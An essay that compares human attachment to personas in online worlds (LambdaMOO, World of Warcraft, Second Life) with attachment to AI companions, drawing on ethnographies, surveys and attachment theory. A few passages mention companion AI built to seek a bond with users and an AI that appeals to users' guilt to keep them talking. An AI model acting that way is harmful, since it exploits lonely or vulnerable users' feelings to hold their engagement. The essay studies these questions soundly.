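# Attachment to virtual personas in online worlds and what it tells us about attachment to AI companions

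## Virtual worlds, personas and AI companions

A virtual world is a computer-run place that many users share and that continues to exist and change while any one of them is logged off. Since at least the early 1990s, people have made friends, fallen in love and mourned one another in virtual worlds, often without ever meeting offline. An AI companion is a conversational AI that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Ethnographers and psychologists have studied relationships in virtual worlds for some thirty years, but have had only a few years to study AI companions in their present form. What they learned about people who loved a character in an online world may also apply to people who love a chatbot, depending on how similarly the two settings work.

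### From text worlds to World of Warcraft

The first virtual worlds were made of text. In 1978 Roy Trubshaw, a student at the University of Essex, began writing MUD (Multi-User Dungeon), which fellow student Richard Bartle developed further. A player logged in from a terminal, read the description of a room and typed commands to move, fight or speak. Everyone else in the room saw the result on their screens. Many imitators followed, and "MUD" became the name for all of them. A MOO (short for "MUD, object-oriented") gave users tools to build the world themselves. In LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto opened to the public in the early 1990s, users could write new rooms and program new objects. There was nothing to win, and people came mostly to talk.

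Both kinds later acquired graphics. The games grew into the massively multiplayer online role-playing game, or MMORPG, a virtual world with goals, levels and groups of players. The best-known example is World of Warcraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2004. Much of the game can't be completed alone, and its largest early dungeons called for up to forty people working together for hours. Strangers rarely manage that, which is one reason players form guilds. A guild is a lasting, named group of players who play together and have their own rules. It typically has ranks, a calendar and a chat channel where members talk about their jobs and children while they wait for others to arrive.

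Second Life is closer to the MOOs. The San Francisco firm Linden Lab launched it in June 2003 without levels or a set objective, and has always denied that it is a game. Its users, known as residents, build most of what is in it and trade their creations in Linden dollars, a currency that has an exchange rate with the US dollar. About a million people used it regularly in 2013, and it is still running. World of Warcraft and Second Life give people different reasons to stay. A World of Warcraft player may log in because thirty-nine others can't start without them, whereas Second Life residents don't need each other for quests, and other people's company is a large part of why they return.

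### Avatars, personas and what persists

An avatar is the figure through which a user acts in a virtual world. In a MUD it is a name and a few lines of description; in Second Life it can be a person, a wolf or a piece of furniture. A persona is a character with a stable name, manner and history that others can recognise and return to. The two usually go together, but a resident who swaps a human body for a fox's and keeps the same name, friends and jokes has a new avatar and the same persona. Opening a second account to avoid being recognised starts a second persona. The definition doesn't specify who or what produces the character, so it applies equally to a guild leader and to a chatbot with a name and a backstory.

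"Persistent" is a common word in writing about virtual worlds, where it can describe a world, a persona or a shared history. A world is persistent if a house that someone builds on Monday is still there on Tuesday. A persona is persistent if it is recognisably the same character from one meeting to the next, and a shared history is persistent if the parties can refer back to what has happened between them. In a virtual world, most of that history is in the players' memories, with screenshots and old gifts as reminders. When a guild moves together from one game to another, it loses the world but keeps its members' personas and shared history. Someone who buys a well-known character's account gets the name and body but none of the history, and the character's old friends will soon notice that it is missing.

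Most AI companions don't inhabit a virtual world. Between conversations, nothing happens to the companion unless its company changes the software. The persona more or less persists, and the history persists to the extent that it is stored.

### Two years as Tom Bukowski

Much of what researchers know about relationships in virtual worlds comes from ethnography, in which a researcher takes part in a community for a long time while observing and interviewing its members. Anthropologists developed the method in villages and on islands. The researcher moves in, learns how people talk, joins in their daily activities and writes notes every evening. The length of the stay matters more than any single technique, because people can put on an act for a week but are unlikely to keep it up for two years, and because the researcher needs months to learn which events are unusual and which are ordinary.

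For *Coming of Age in Second Life* (2008), Tom Boellstorff, an anthropologist at the University of California, Irvine, did largely conventional fieldwork in a virtual world. He spent more than two years among Second Life's residents as the avatar Tom Bukowski, keeping a house there, joining in residents' activities and interviewing them. He studied standard anthropological subjects, including money, gender, sex, conflict and sense of place, and described friendships and love affairs that residents took seriously. His decision to do the research inside Second Life, without seeking residents out offline, shapes what we can learn from the book. He reasoned that residents mostly knew each other only in-world, so a study of their culture should meet them on the same terms.

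Staying in-world is a reasonable way to study a culture, but it leaves gaps for anyone who wants to know whether such relationships are good for people. The ethnographer hears about a resident's offline marriage or job only from the resident. The method also can't produce percentages, and it tends to miss people who tried the world for an evening and never returned. It does give a better account than any questionnaire of what a relationship in such a world consists of from day to day and which rules the people in it hold each other to.

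### What an AI companion is made of

The avatars that users meet in virtual worlds are controlled by other people, whereas an AI companion consists of a language model, a persona description and stored memories, all of which a company can alter.

The language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Its maker then trains it further, partly for tone. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), notes that developers of all kinds of chatbot now put effort into such "persona" or "character" training, so even a general assistant has a manner of its own.

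The persona description is ordinary prose in which the company or the user gives the companion a name, an age, a temperament and perhaps a family background. The software places this text before the conversation so that the model replies in character. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that in some apps users write a backstory that serves as the companion's memories, and that some companions come with an anxiety disorder.

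A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so a companion's memory has to be built separately. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, used in a month-long experiment on AI that seeks a bond with its users. After each conversation, a second model summarised facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, the advice the AI had given and anything it had stated about its own identity. Daily summaries fed into weekly ones. The software added the summaries to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Participants rated whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average was 83.6 with the memory version and 33.0 without it. Commercial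 systems vary in the details, but in a set-up like this one the companion has only summaries of past conversations, so it cannot recall anything they leave out, even if the user remembers it well.

AI companions are also commercial products controlled by a company. Scientific American reported in May 2025 that more than half a billion people had downloaded products such as Replika and Xiaoice, with tens of millions using them each month by the firms' own figures. Basic use tends to be free. Fees of $10 to $20 a month buy more control over the companion's looks and traits, and Replika charges for certain relationship types, including partner and spouse. The company can also replace the underlying model, rewrite the persona, clear the memory or shut down the app, as the makers of Soulmate did in 2023. Linden Lab could likewise close its virtual world, Second Life, but it could not rewrite a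 resident's friend, because that friend is another person.

### Companions that people did not set out to find

The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) defines AI companions as digital personas that developers design to simulate meaningful social relationships, often with avatars, adjustable personalities and long-term memory. Replika fits this definition well, but a companion described in Tait's *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (BBC Science Focus, 2026) does not. Vera (a pseudonym), a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts whose husband works long hours, began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She found Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, personable and intuitive, and by November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of it named Theodore, or Teddy. "I didn't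 go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait; "it just kind of happened."

Rob, a software engineer in the same article, wrote his own platform for his AI girlfriend, Lani. It uses several language models at once. No companion company can rewrite her persona or delete her memory, but the firms that make the models can still change them.

Cases like Vera's show why it is better to define AI companions by how people use them than by what they were designed for. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) starts with applications that prompt emotional engagement, but acknowledges that people can also use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as companions. JCOTS goes further and finds that the distinction between companion products and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy. That seems a little too strong, because in a study that JCOTS cites, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents'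 mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, while companion chatbots did so only 22.2% of the time. The type of product can make a large difference to what happens in a conversation, even though it does not reliably show who is using a chatbot as a companion.

### How many people

Before their experiment began, Kirk and colleagues asked its 2,028 UK participants about their past use of AI. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Kirk and colleagues also report that 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used AI designed for companionship, but they don't specify which group these percentages describe. According to a caption in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey, they are shares of the people who reported such use, and each person could name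 several products. So roughly 22% of all participants had used a general assistant for these purposes, and fewer than 2% had used a dedicated companion.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a newer British survey of 2,002 adults, conducted in December 2025. Among people who used language models at least weekly, 31% sought personal or emotional support from them at least occasionally. That is about a fifth of everyone surveyed, which is roughly consistent with the earlier survey. But the figure for companion products is much higher than in the earlier survey. Of the whole sample, 20.2% had at some point used an AI companion (the report's examples are Replika and Character.AI), and about 9% did so weekly or more. Use of these products could hardly have grown that much in half a year. The difference is partly because this figure includes anyone who had ever used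 a companion, not just those who had in the past year, and nearly a third of these users had tried one only once or twice. But some respondents were probably also counting a general assistant they talk to as a companion.

Both British samples came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and they probably overstate how common all this is. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey they cite. Kirk and colleagues' participants had also just signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI.

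US figures are lower when the survey question is narrower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026 with a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. One in ten adults, or about a fifth of chatbot users, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that only 4% of adults used them for companionship.

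Three months later, a poll by Elon University in North Carolina produced a much larger number. It found that 27% of US adult internet users had significant social or emotional interactions with language models, and that a third of those considered the bot a friend (*Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 2026). The 1,000 people in the main sample all used AI for emotional or social purposes already, so that third is about 9% of American adults who are online (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). This is still twice Pew's figure for companionship, most likely because the questions were worded differently. Many people who would call a chatbot a friend may not think of what they do with it as companionship. Someone like Vera, in her first year of asking about dog food, would have answered no to both questions.

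## What attachment is, and how it differs from liking, habit and addiction

Psychologists use "attachment" for a particular kind of bond, which shows mainly in what people do when they are frightened or when the other is gone. Many pleasant friendships don't meet that definition, so someone who tells a pollster that a chatbot is a friend may not be attached to it. Researchers disagree about whether users of AI companions are attached, addicted, both or neither, partly because they disagree about what the words mean.

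### The four markers

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why young children stay close to the people who look after them, and why separation upsets them so much. He proposed that humans are born with a system that makes them seek out a particular protective person when they are in danger or distress. Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who had worked with Bowlby, devised a way to observe this system called the Strange Situation, in which a one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room while the mother leaves and comes back. Many children explore the toys while she is there, cry when she leaves, go straight to her when she returns, and start playing again once she has comforted them.

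That scene contains all four markers of attachment. The child tries to stay near the mother (proximity maintenance), is upset when she leaves (separation distress), goes to her for comfort (safe haven), and feels confident enough to explore when she is there (secure base). The secure base is easy to overlook because it shows when the person is busy with something else. For example, an adult might dare to take a job in another city because they have someone to phone if it goes badly.

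In a 1989 article on attachment after infancy, Ainsworth added that the other person must matter as an individual whom nobody else can replace. A child who wants her mother won't settle for an equally kind stranger. Psychologists have applied the theory to romantic partners, pets, celebrities and objects.

### Caregiving is a separate system

Attachment makes people look for protection when they are distressed, while a separate caregiving system makes them offer it when someone else seems distressed or vulnerable. A toddler is attached to a parent, whereas the parent's side of the bond is mostly caregiving. In adult couples, each partner usually does both.

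A user who never needs comfort from a chatbot may still feel bad about leaving it alone, and an AI that appeals to that feeling can keep them in the conversation. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 Chinese adults who had emotional relationships with AI, 35 of them romantic. Twenty said they confided in the AI when they were distressed. Five spoke of guilt, for instance at neglecting it, and four described responding to its moods, such as by comforting it. The counts include only what people brought up in interviews of about half an hour, so they may understate how common such feelings are. Still, they suggest that some users do feel and act as caregivers towards an AI, though this is less prominent than seeking comfort from it.

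### Anthropomorphism, parasocial bonds and companionship

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts or feelings to something that isn't human. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) summarises a theory by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo that people do this more when their knowledge of humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to predict what the thing will do, and when they lack human company. People can also treat a machine socially without anthropomorphising it. In experiments from the 1990s, people were polite to computers while denying that computers deserved it.

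Anthropomorphism is different from attachment. People name their cars and sell them without regret, and a child can be attached to a blanket without thinking it is alive. Anthropomorphism is also not a sign of trouble in itself. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a survey of 666 companion users in China, found that those who saw their AI as more humanlike reported more problematic dependence on it, but also felt that it met more of their psychological needs.

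A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know the person. Horton and Wohl described it in 1956, when radio and television were making audiences feel they knew a presenter. The idea only partly fits AI companions because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a chatbot responds in real time, adapts to the user and may remember earlier conversations. It fits guildmates even less, since they are people who know the player. A parasocial bond can also be an attachment if a fan turns to the celebrity's work for comfort and grieves when the celebrity dies.

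Companionship is friendly company. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's jokes every day and never think of turning to it after a bad medical result.

### Liking, wanting and habit

Liking something means getting pleasure from it, and wanting it means feeling driven to get it. The two usually go together, but neuroscientists have separated them in experiments. In the late 1980s, Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and a colleague at the University of Michigan destroyed most of the dopamine-producing connections in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, even with food in front of them. But when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, they licked their lips like any other rat. They still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. Robinson and Berridge later argued that in addiction, repeated drug use strengthens the wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

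In everyday life, a person who opens an app many times a day and closes it irritated each time wants it without liking it. Someone can also like without wanting, as when they enjoy a conversation but don't think about it again for a month. Attachment includes wanting, because people seek out those they are attached to, but they seek comfort and security as well as pleasure. A long marriage can include many unenjoyable evenings and still give both people a safe haven.

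Habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little thought, such as opening a game after dinner because you always do. In a 21-day randomised trial, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion, though few people would call themselves attached to a word game.

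How often people use a companion is therefore a poor measure of attachment, although the two are related. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* reports a survey of long-term users in mainland China, in which the association between frequency of use and emotional attachment was 0.438, where 1 would be a perfect match. If this is a simple correlation, frequency accounts for about a fifth of the differences in attachment between users.

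### Dependence and addiction

Dependence is use that a person finds hard to control and continues even though it crowds out other things or does harm. Calling it addiction is a stronger, clinical claim. The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed that all behavioural addictions share six components, and *Addicted to love?*, a Brazilian study of a questionnaire based on them, describes what each would mean in a romance. The partner is at the centre of the person's thoughts (salience). The person needs more and more time with the partner (tolerance), uses the partner to cope with stress (mood modification) and feels irritable or sleeps badly when they are apart (withdrawal). Attempts to cut down fail (relapse), and the preoccupation interferes with work or study (conflict).

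A person six months into a happy love affair could meet the first four of these. Mood modification is very close to using someone as a safe haven, and withdrawal is close to separation distress. An addiction checklist will therefore pick up much ordinary attachment unless it gives most weight to harm and failed attempts to stop. *I Can't Do without You*, a review of treatments for affective dependence, quotes Griffiths making a similar distinction: "healthy enthusiasms add to life, whereas addictions take away from it".

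Research on chatbots has often blurred the line between attachment and addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of studies on problematic AI use, describes one study that defined AI addiction as becoming excessively attached to an AI and finding it hard to stop. By that definition, nobody could be addicted to an AI without being attached to it. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with needing the tool for a task. A programmer who can't work during an outage might then score like someone who relies on the chatbot for comfort. Other questionnaires measure closeness but label it dependence.

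Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, think chatbot addiction exists. They derived three types from Reddit posts: escapist roleplays, pseudosocial companions and epistemic rabbit holes. Only the pseudosocial type is mainly about a relationship, so even if they are right, much chatbot addiction would involve little attachment. People who post about being addicted have also diagnosed themselves. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and psychiatrists took years to agree on one even for video games.

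### Two constructed cases

Marek and Nadia are invented, to test these definitions on people whose behaviour looks alike from the outside.

Marek plays a healer in a World of Warcraft guild and logs in every evening because the guild expects it. He loved the game for a year but now finds it dull. When the servers are down, he watches a film and feels relieved. When his father went into hospital, he phoned his sister and told the guild only to explain his absence. His playing time would worry some parents and count as a warning sign on most questionnaires, but he shows no separation distress and doesn't use the guild as a safe haven. He keeps playing out of duty and some habit. If the evenings are ruining his marriage, he has a serious problem, but it isn't attachment. He might be wrong about himself, though. If the guild broke up and he badly missed one of its members, he would have been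 attached to her all along, rather than to the guild.

Nadia confides in a chatbot every night and sleeps badly when it is down. This could be attachment or habit. It looks like proximity maintenance, safe haven and separation distress together, but someone who always falls asleep to an audiobook also sleeps badly when the player breaks. It would help to know whether an equally capable and kind chatbot could replace hers. If it could, she depends on a service or a routine, but if only this one will do, the bond is of the kind Ainsworth described. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* starts from the observation that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion.

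Suppose no other chatbot will do for Nadia. Whether the bond is good for her depends on what she does during the day. She might talk through an old quarrel with the chatbot at night and phone her brother in the morning, which is what a secure base would make possible. Or she might have stopped phoning anyone because the chatbot is easier. She would sleep equally badly without it in both cases, as people do when a spouse is away, so her bad sleep doesn't show whether the bond is good for her.

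### Do users of AI companions show all four markers?

Julian De Freitas (2026), a consumer psychologist at Harvard Business School, argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that people can become attached to AI companions and feel the urge to care for them. He calls them "hyper" targets because he thinks no other attachment figure combines apparent empathy, constant availability and validation without judgment. Several of the main studies he cites are his own team's, and the evidence varies a lot from one marker of attachment to another.

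De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users as evidence of proximity maintenance. All of them talked to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked. Habit could explain that behavior, so a survey of closeness is stronger evidence of attachment. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about.

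Separation distress has the best support, because companies have changed companions without warning and users have posted about their grief. De Freitas and his colleagues also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion or other things they were fond of, including apps, cars and game characters. The users expected the other losses to be about as disappointing, but a pet was the only one they expected to mourn more than the companion. They weren't asked about guildmates, which would have been a useful comparison. In Chen and colleagues' interviews, 33 of the 52 participants described negative reactions to the AI being unavailable or losing its memory. All of them already had an emotional relationship with AI, and one question asked them to imagine the chat history being erased, so the share among ordinary users is surely lower.

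The experiments on comfort are good, but they are weaker evidence about attachment than De Freitas suggests. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. The relief recurred each day for a week but did not build up. (In a trial by other researchers, texting with a randomly assigned student relieved loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.) If people feel better after talking to a companion they have no history with, it can comfort them without a bond. A safe haven is something a person in trouble turns to in preference to the alternatives. The evidence that people use companions this way is weaker. In a 2025 survey, 12% of American teenagers used them for emotional or mental health support.

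De Freitas himself calls the evidence for the secure base the most tentative. He cites a six-week trial in which students given a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students given nothing. He also cites the 18% of teenagers who practise social interactions with companions, and Guingrich and Graziano's trial, where people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported more benefit to their human relationships. But chatting had no overall effect on relationships in that trial, and teenagers can practise with a chatbot without caring about the chatbot. None of these studies tested for a secure base, which would mean that people dare to do more because they have a companion to come back to.

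The opposing view comes from a review by Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and colleagues, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they assessed 12 studies of robots and chatbots against the same four markers and against strict criteria for addiction. They concluded that people form meaningful connections, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Ten of the studies were peer-reviewed and two were preprints. The original search records had been lost, so the reviewers went back and checked every source, and they describe the set as non-exhaustive.

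The two sides partly rely on the same data. One of the 12 studies is a survey of student users of Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. De Freitas cites what appears to be the same survey as evidence of a safe haven, because 3% of the students said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. Impram and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a scale of social support measures whether people feel helped, not whether they prefer the helper to others, miss it when it is gone or explore more because of it. The 3% is an important finding, but it isn't evidence of attachment, since a stranger on a crisis line can also prevent a suicide.

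Their review has its own weaknesses. It covers work only up to 2025 and includes remote-controlled field robots alongside language models, although it sorts them by type. Users may also be attached even if the studies fall short of showing it.

De Freitas's evidence for the four markers comes mostly from four different sets of people. Attachment is a relation between one person and one figure, but all of his findings could come from a population in which some users visit constantly, others grieve and others feel comforted, with few people doing all of these. Better studies of single markers wouldn't rule that out. Some evidence does count against it. After updates to Replika and ChatGPT, Reddit users who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to long for its old version and to show signs of poor mental health, so at least some markers do occur together.

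To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure all four markers in the same users over months. Chen and colleagues mention a questionnaire by Hu and colleagues (2025) that covers all four. Chen's own questionnaire, tested on 673 Chinese users, has a scale for separation anxiety but none for a secure base. The AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants, also lacks a secure-base scale; it measures emotional closeness, social substitution and moral regard for the AI. Testing for a secure base also requires an experiment. Researchers could give people a daunting task after a few minutes with their own companion, an unfamiliar chatbot of equal quality, or a favourite game. If people attempt more after talking to their own companion, De Freitas is right about the secure base, the marker he is least sure of. To show addiction, researchers would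 need evidence of repeated failed attempts to cut down, and of harm caused by the use rather than by earlier loneliness.

Until someone does this work, the most reasonable view is that some users of AI companions are attached in nearly the full sense, though nobody knows how many or whether their companions serve as a secure base.

### When an attachment is unhealthy

A strong bond can be healthy, and people can grieve its loss without being ill. An insecure attachment style is also different from an unhealthy attachment. Dolan notes that people with high attachment anxiety, who worry about rejection in their human relationships, report more problematic chatbot use. They are at greater risk, but many anxious people have bonds that do them good.

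A workable definition is that an attachment to a persona is unhealthy if, over a sustained period, at least one of the following is true:

- **Loss of control.** The person tries to cut down and can't, or keeps spending far more time or money than they intended.
- **Displacement.** The bond takes time or effort away from other people, to a degree that damages those relationships or leaves the person more isolated.
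- **Persistence without benefit.** The person no longer gets comfort, pleasure or confidence from the bond and still can't let it go.

The definition applies to a guildmate, a game character or a chatbot, whether or not the persona has feelings. It doesn't require all four markers, since a bond may be unhealthy because it has stopped giving someone confidence. Displacement has to be a matter of degree, because every new friend takes some time from the old ones. Marek doesn't meet the definition, however bad things get at home, because he isn't attached. Nadia meets it only in the version where she has stopped phoning people.

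Persistence without benefit means continuing to want something after one has stopped liking it. It is the hardest of the three to detect because the person may deny it, and an outsider may mistake a dull month for the end of the benefit. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a similar concept, "AI attachment dysregulation", which means being unable to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, with lasting distress or disruption to daily life. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. Researchers would still have to show that it predicts harm better than the strength of the bond does.

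## How people in virtual worlds come to treat relationships as real

Many people think of a virtual world as a toy when they first log in. Months later, some of them are keeping promises to a friend they know only as an elf or a squirrel, and feel wronged when the friend lets them down. They still know what is on the screen, but they now treat the relationship as real, acting as though it carries obligations and either side could hurt the other. Whether they are right is a separate question. Some people who have written about virtual worlds went through this change themselves, so their accounts are a good source on how it happens.

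### The assault in LambdaMOO

On a Monday night in March 1993, a young man at New York University used a character called Mr. Bungle to attack several others in LambdaMOO, the text world that Pavel Curtis ran on a Xerox computer. He used a "voodoo doll", a program that displayed actions under other characters' names although their users had typed nothing. Those users read on their screens that their characters were performing violent sexual acts on Mr. Bungle, on one another and on themselves. Residents threw Mr. Bungle out of the living room where the attack began, but the doll worked at any distance, and he continued until an old-timer shut him in a cage. The journalist Julian Dibbell reconstructed that night and its aftermath in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993).

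One of the victims was a doctoral student in Seattle whose character, legba, was a trickster spirit of no fixed gender. She posted a furious message the next evening, and later told Dibbell that she had been crying as she wrote it. She had used LambdaMOO for a long time, and the strength of her reaction baffled her. A day later she asked for Mr. Bungle to be "toaded", which in LambdaMOO meant deleting the character and the account. Within 24 hours, as many as fifty residents backed her and about a dozen objected. Only the administrators, known as wizards, could toad someone, and they had announced four months earlier that they would no longer settle disputes between users.

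About thirty people met to discuss the case. Mr. Bungle attended, and when they asked why he had done it, he called it "purely a sequence of events with no consequence on my RL [real-life] existence." After nearly three hours the meeting ended without a decision, and one of the wizards, acting on his own authority, deleted Mr. Bungle. When Curtis came back from a business trip, he set up petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. Within eight months residents had a command for ejecting violent guests and a system of arbitration.

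The residents understood that the attack was made of text and was not a physical rape, but they also believed it had hurt someone. Some asked whether the university could discipline the user or whether California's law on obscene phone calls applied, but few wanted to pursue either. They saw the attack as an offence committed in LambdaMOO that its community should punish. When one man suggested that it might be better to release violent tendencies there than offline, the others disapproved so strongly that he apologised.

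Many beginners shared Mr. Bungle's view. Dibbell writes that newcomers, who arrive as anonymous guests, often mistake the place for a playpen. They change once they have a fixed character, because other people remember what it does and they start to care about its reputation. Dibbell changed in a similar way. When he wandered into the meeting as a beginner, he couldn't quite take the idea of virtual rape seriously. After he had read the whole debate and got to know some of the victims and witnesses, he found it hard to remember why he hadn't taken it seriously.

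That is only Dibbell's experience, and he warns readers that he may be too immersed in LambdaMOO to be a good guide to it. The fifty people who backed legba were a small part of a population of more than a thousand, and anyone who thought the affair silly had little reason to join in. *LambdaMOO as Identitopia* (2024), a feminist rereading of the case, points out that Dibbell's article attracted many people to LambdaMOO. Those people had already read that events there could hurt people, so the fact that they later took such events seriously is weaker evidence than legba's surprise at her own tears.

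### Strangers and relatives in World of Warcraft

Bonnie Nardi, an anthropologist at the University of California, Irvine, had tried to keep her children away from video games and did not expect to like World of Warcraft. *My Life as a Night Elf Priest* (2010) draws on nearly three years of her playing it, from December 2005 to October 2008, typically for about 20 hours a week. She and her students also did around 200 interviews, most of them face to face, and she spent a month studying players in Beijing. The game first interested her when a stranger cast spells to strengthen her character, without being asked, while it was resting in the woods. She was touched, and realised that there were people all around her.

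Nardi took longer to find people she liked. She spent a few weeks in her first guild and felt little connection to anyone. She loved the second, but then its young leader, Loro, disappeared without a word, and the schoolteacher who replaced him quit after breaking up with the boyfriend who had brought her into the game. In the third, Nardi again failed to connect with anyone. Then Loro resurfaced in a guild she calls Scarlet Raven and persuaded its officers to invite her, and she stayed for two years. So even someone who was looking for company and had a professional reason to persevere felt at home in only two of four guilds.

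The guild Scarlet Raven had about 200 members, a fifth of them women. Its members included a truck driver, an architect, a firefighter and a bartender, and Nardi noticed that she would rarely have spent her evenings with such a mix of people otherwise. Most messages in the guild's shared channel were jokes or were about the game. More personal conversations took place in "whispers", the game's private messages, where Nardi thinks a feeling of intimacy could grow without the rest of the guild seeing it. One of the guild's leaders called it "one big extended family", but added that some members barely knew each other.

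The comparison with a family fits how Scarlet Raven's members behaved better than how close they were. They would pause a raid (a large group's attack on a dungeon) while somebody settled a baby. They put up with a teenager who tended to leave halfway through, and the officers expelled a young man the day after he posted a link to a pornographic site. Someone could have duties to the group, and have others make allowances for them, without having a close friend there.

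Many players also brought their closest relationships into the game. A 53-year-old mother of seven told Nardi she was thrilled when her eldest son, who lived in another state and had grown distant, took up the game, because they now talked far more, both inside it and outside. A married couple named their characters Toast and Jam. One man got his brother to start playing and was glad they had something to talk about. These relationships were already real before the game, so some of the warmth a visitor finds in a guild began elsewhere.

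The sociologist T. L. Taylor found the same overlap between game and family in EverQuest, an older MMORPG that she began studying in 1999. Her book *Play Between Worlds* (2006) opens at a hotel where players had gathered for a convention. Boellstorff (2008), in *Ethnographic Methods and Virtual Worlds*, considers it an excellent example of research on the places where virtual and offline life meet. Taylor and Mikael Jakobsson also compared EverQuest's networks of trust and favours to the Mafia in *The Sopranos*. Players got into good groups because somebody vouched for them, much as Loro vouched for Nardi.

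Tyler Pace, Shaowen Bardzell and Jeffrey Bardzell looked more directly at intimacy in *The Rogue in the Lovely Black Dress* (2010). They analysed World of Warcraft players' accounts of their own intimate experiences, rather than following a community over time. In these accounts, closeness tended to begin in mundane activities, such as doing quests together, and players valued giving and receiving help. Feelings passed easily between the game and life outside it. The passage of time also affected how players understood an experience, which is a reason for caution. People describing how they fell in love already know how it ended, and may find significance in an evening of quests that seemed ordinary at the time.

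### Love and family in Second Life

Residents of Second Life also formed ties that they took seriously, even though it has no monsters for people to fight together. *Ethnography put to good use* (Ciotlăuş, 2010) recounts what Boellstorff found there in more than two years of fieldwork. Friendship was the foundation of social life, and socialising was what residents did most. They were drawn to places where other people already were. Because the software could not hold a large crowd in one spot, even public events were fairly intimate. Residents gave things away, made newcomers welcome and listened to strangers' personal problems. There was cruelty too, including vandalism and programs that moved other people's avatars against their will, as the voodoo doll had done in LambdaMOO, but residents of Second Life generally ignored it.

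People in Second Life could fall in love while knowing little about each other. Couples formed their relationships through what they did together in the virtual world. They built a house, moved in together and often held a wedding, and some felt that this relationship was more real than their offline one. Others formed families. One resident whose avatar was a child would not go to sleep in Second Life until her mother there had told her a bedtime story, and she described her offline life as her avatar's dream.

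Some of the best evidence that Second Life residents took their relationships seriously is that some felt enough obligation to their friends to hide from them. Some created a second account, an "escape alt", so they could log in without their friends knowing. Others pretended to be away from the keyboard when a conversation became awkward. According to a 2008 review on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, some residents also planned for their own deaths by leaving their offline spouse a sealed envelope explaining what to tell their Second Life spouse.

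None of this shows how common such devotion was. In *Balancing Act*, another review of Boellstorff's book, Christopher Friend describes the relationships in it as fast-paced but emotionally significant. He regrets that more than 10,000 pages of field notes became only 116 pages about life in Second Life.

*Friendship, Closeness and Disclosure in Second Life* reports on Heider and Massanari's four-year study of how residents communicated and became close. Early theories of online communication had predicted that people who could not see or hear each other would form shallower relationships. Heider and Massanari conclude that their ethnography contradicts some of the earlier research and supports other parts of it. Their position is more careful than that of enthusiasts in the early 1990s, who sometimes argued that people online could be whoever they claimed to be. Heider and Massanari cite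 later work showing that race, gender and power continue to affect how people treat each other online.

### From stranger to someone who matters

The ethnographies suggest six things that help a relationship become real to the people in it. No researcher proposes all six as a sequence. I inferred the sequence by comparing their findings, and people probably skip some steps and take others in a different order. The first three require only two parties and something to do, while the other three work mainly because third parties are watching or remember, and this difference matters for the comparison with AI companions.

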